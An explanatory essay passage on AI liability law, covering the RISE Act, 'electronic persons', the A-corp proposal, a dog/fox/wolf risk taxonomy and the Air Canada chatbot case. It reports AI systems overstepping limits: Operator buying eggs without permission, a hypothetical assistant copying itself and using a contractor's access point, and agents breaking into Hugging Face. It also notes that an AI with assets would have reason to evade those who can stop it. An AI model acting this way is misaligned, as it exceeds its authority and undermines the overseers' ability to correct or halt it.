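Supporters expect companies to be more open about their practices if openness does not expose them to lawsuits. The risk is real, since a robotics company's near-miss records can be used as evidence against it. Haykel objects that the auditors would depend on fees from the developers they certify, so they might compete by being lenient, and the attorney general might lack the expertise to notice. Haykel also argues that an audit can go out of date within months and that companies with the worst products could decline to take part.

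Haykel's most persuasive objection is that nobody yet knows how to certify reliability. OpenAI built its Operator agent to ask before spending money, and tested it before release. In February 2025, Operator bought eggs for a reporter for $31.43 without permission. World models have the same problem, and the nurse could lose the claim because of a certificate based on tests in which nobody was hidden behind a bed.

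Another weakness of the RISE Act is that it would write Elish's moral crumple zone into law by making the professional responsible for the system's errors. A doctor with 30 seconds to review a recommendation might have no realistic chance of catching the mistake. The bill would probably not cover the hospital's delivery robot, because the robot gives no professional advice.

Haykel suggests narrower protections, such as a limit on damages for certified developers, or immunity from claims by customers but not by bystanders, which would leave the nurse's claim intact. But developers already get most of this protection from their contracts. A company whose terms limit customers' damages to 12 months' fees has little reason to accept an audit in return for the same protection. A cap on damages to bystanders would be a stronger incentive, but it would limit what the nurse could recover.

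### Electronic persons

Some lawyers think the AI system itself should be liable. In a non-binding resolution in February 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider creating, in the long run, a legal status for the most sophisticated autonomous robots. These "electronic persons" would be responsible for repairing the damage they caused. More than 150 experts opposed the idea in an open letter the following year, and the Commission did not adopt it. By 2020 the Parliament had concluded that AI systems did not need legal personality.

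A newer proposal, *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026), starts from the difficulty of telling software agents apart. In its hypothetical example, an assistant makes 17 copies of itself to speed up someone's home internet. The copies consult other companies' agents, and three months later the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's access point. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can establish which one decided to use the access point.

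Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" identification, which connects each action to a responsible human, from "thick" identification, which picks out AI agents with stable goals so that a penalty affects the agent that caused the harm. Their solution to both is the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AI systems run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued, and its actions would have legal effect only if they carried its digital certificate. Because AI systems need money and computing power to pursue almost any goal, the ones running an A-corp would take care to avoid paying damages, even if they had no interest in obeying the law.

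The hospital robot does not need legal status of its own. It is a physical machine with a serial number, so the hospital can identify it and its maker. Fining the robot would not change its route, because its cost function includes time and collisions but not money. An engineer could add fines to the function, but raising the penalty for a collision would be easier.

The theory fits long-running software agents better. But if a system has assets, and being stopped would cost it money it needs for its goals, it has more reason to avoid the people who can stop it.

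### Dogs, foxes and wolves

Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center draw on medieval English animal law, as Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* explains. They sort AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether a person or organisation can answer for them:

| | Someone is accountable | Nobody is accountable |
|---|---|---|
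| Low risk | Pomeranian: a city's advice chatbot | Fox: an open model that thousands of developers have modified |
| High risk | Pit bull: a driverless car | Wolf: agents that earn money and create more agents |

The hospital robot counts as a "pit bull", so its owners would be liable and regulators would watch it closely. For "wolves", which are systems without owners, the group recommends keeping them away from anything dangerous and requiring digital "dog tags" that identify an agent's owner and permissions. Weinstock also suggests treating agents that nobody can trace to a human somewhat like corporations, with industry insurance pools or public funds to compensate victims.

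The magazine compares the wolf scenario to OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face in July 2026. That example is a poor argument for a new legal status, because investigators could identify the agents' developer, and California's attorney general sued it on 16 November over the attack.

### Why critics call legal status a shield

Companies have already tried to blame their software. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that a passenger could claim a bereavement discount after buying a ticket. According to Barnes Law's *AI Liability In Business Contracts* (2026), a Canadian tribunal treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website, not as an independent entity responsible for its own statements, and held the airline liable. If the chatbot had been a legal person, the airline would have had a better argument that it was not responsible. Hindustan Times' *AI has feelings?* makes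 the same point about AI companies, whose lawyers could answer a claim with "the AI did it".

The bigger problem is that an A-corp may not have enough money to pay damages. If the robotics company put each robot into its own A-corp with $50,000 in assets, a nurse awarded $600,000 could collect only $50,000 from the A-corp and would have to pursue its owners for the rest. Arbel and colleagues would hold owners responsible where they could reasonably have prevented the harm. The nurse would therefore have to prove that the owners were careless, which product liability was meant to make unnecessary.

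A legislature could require each A-corp to carry $1 million of insurance, which would pay the nurse in full. But the same insurance would work just as well if the robotics company bought it, without any new legal person. Legal status offers more where there is no known company to sue. But the people behind an untraceable agent have the least reason to register it, and Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary adoption would not be enough. A registration law would depend on banks and cloud providers refusing to deal with agents without a certificate.
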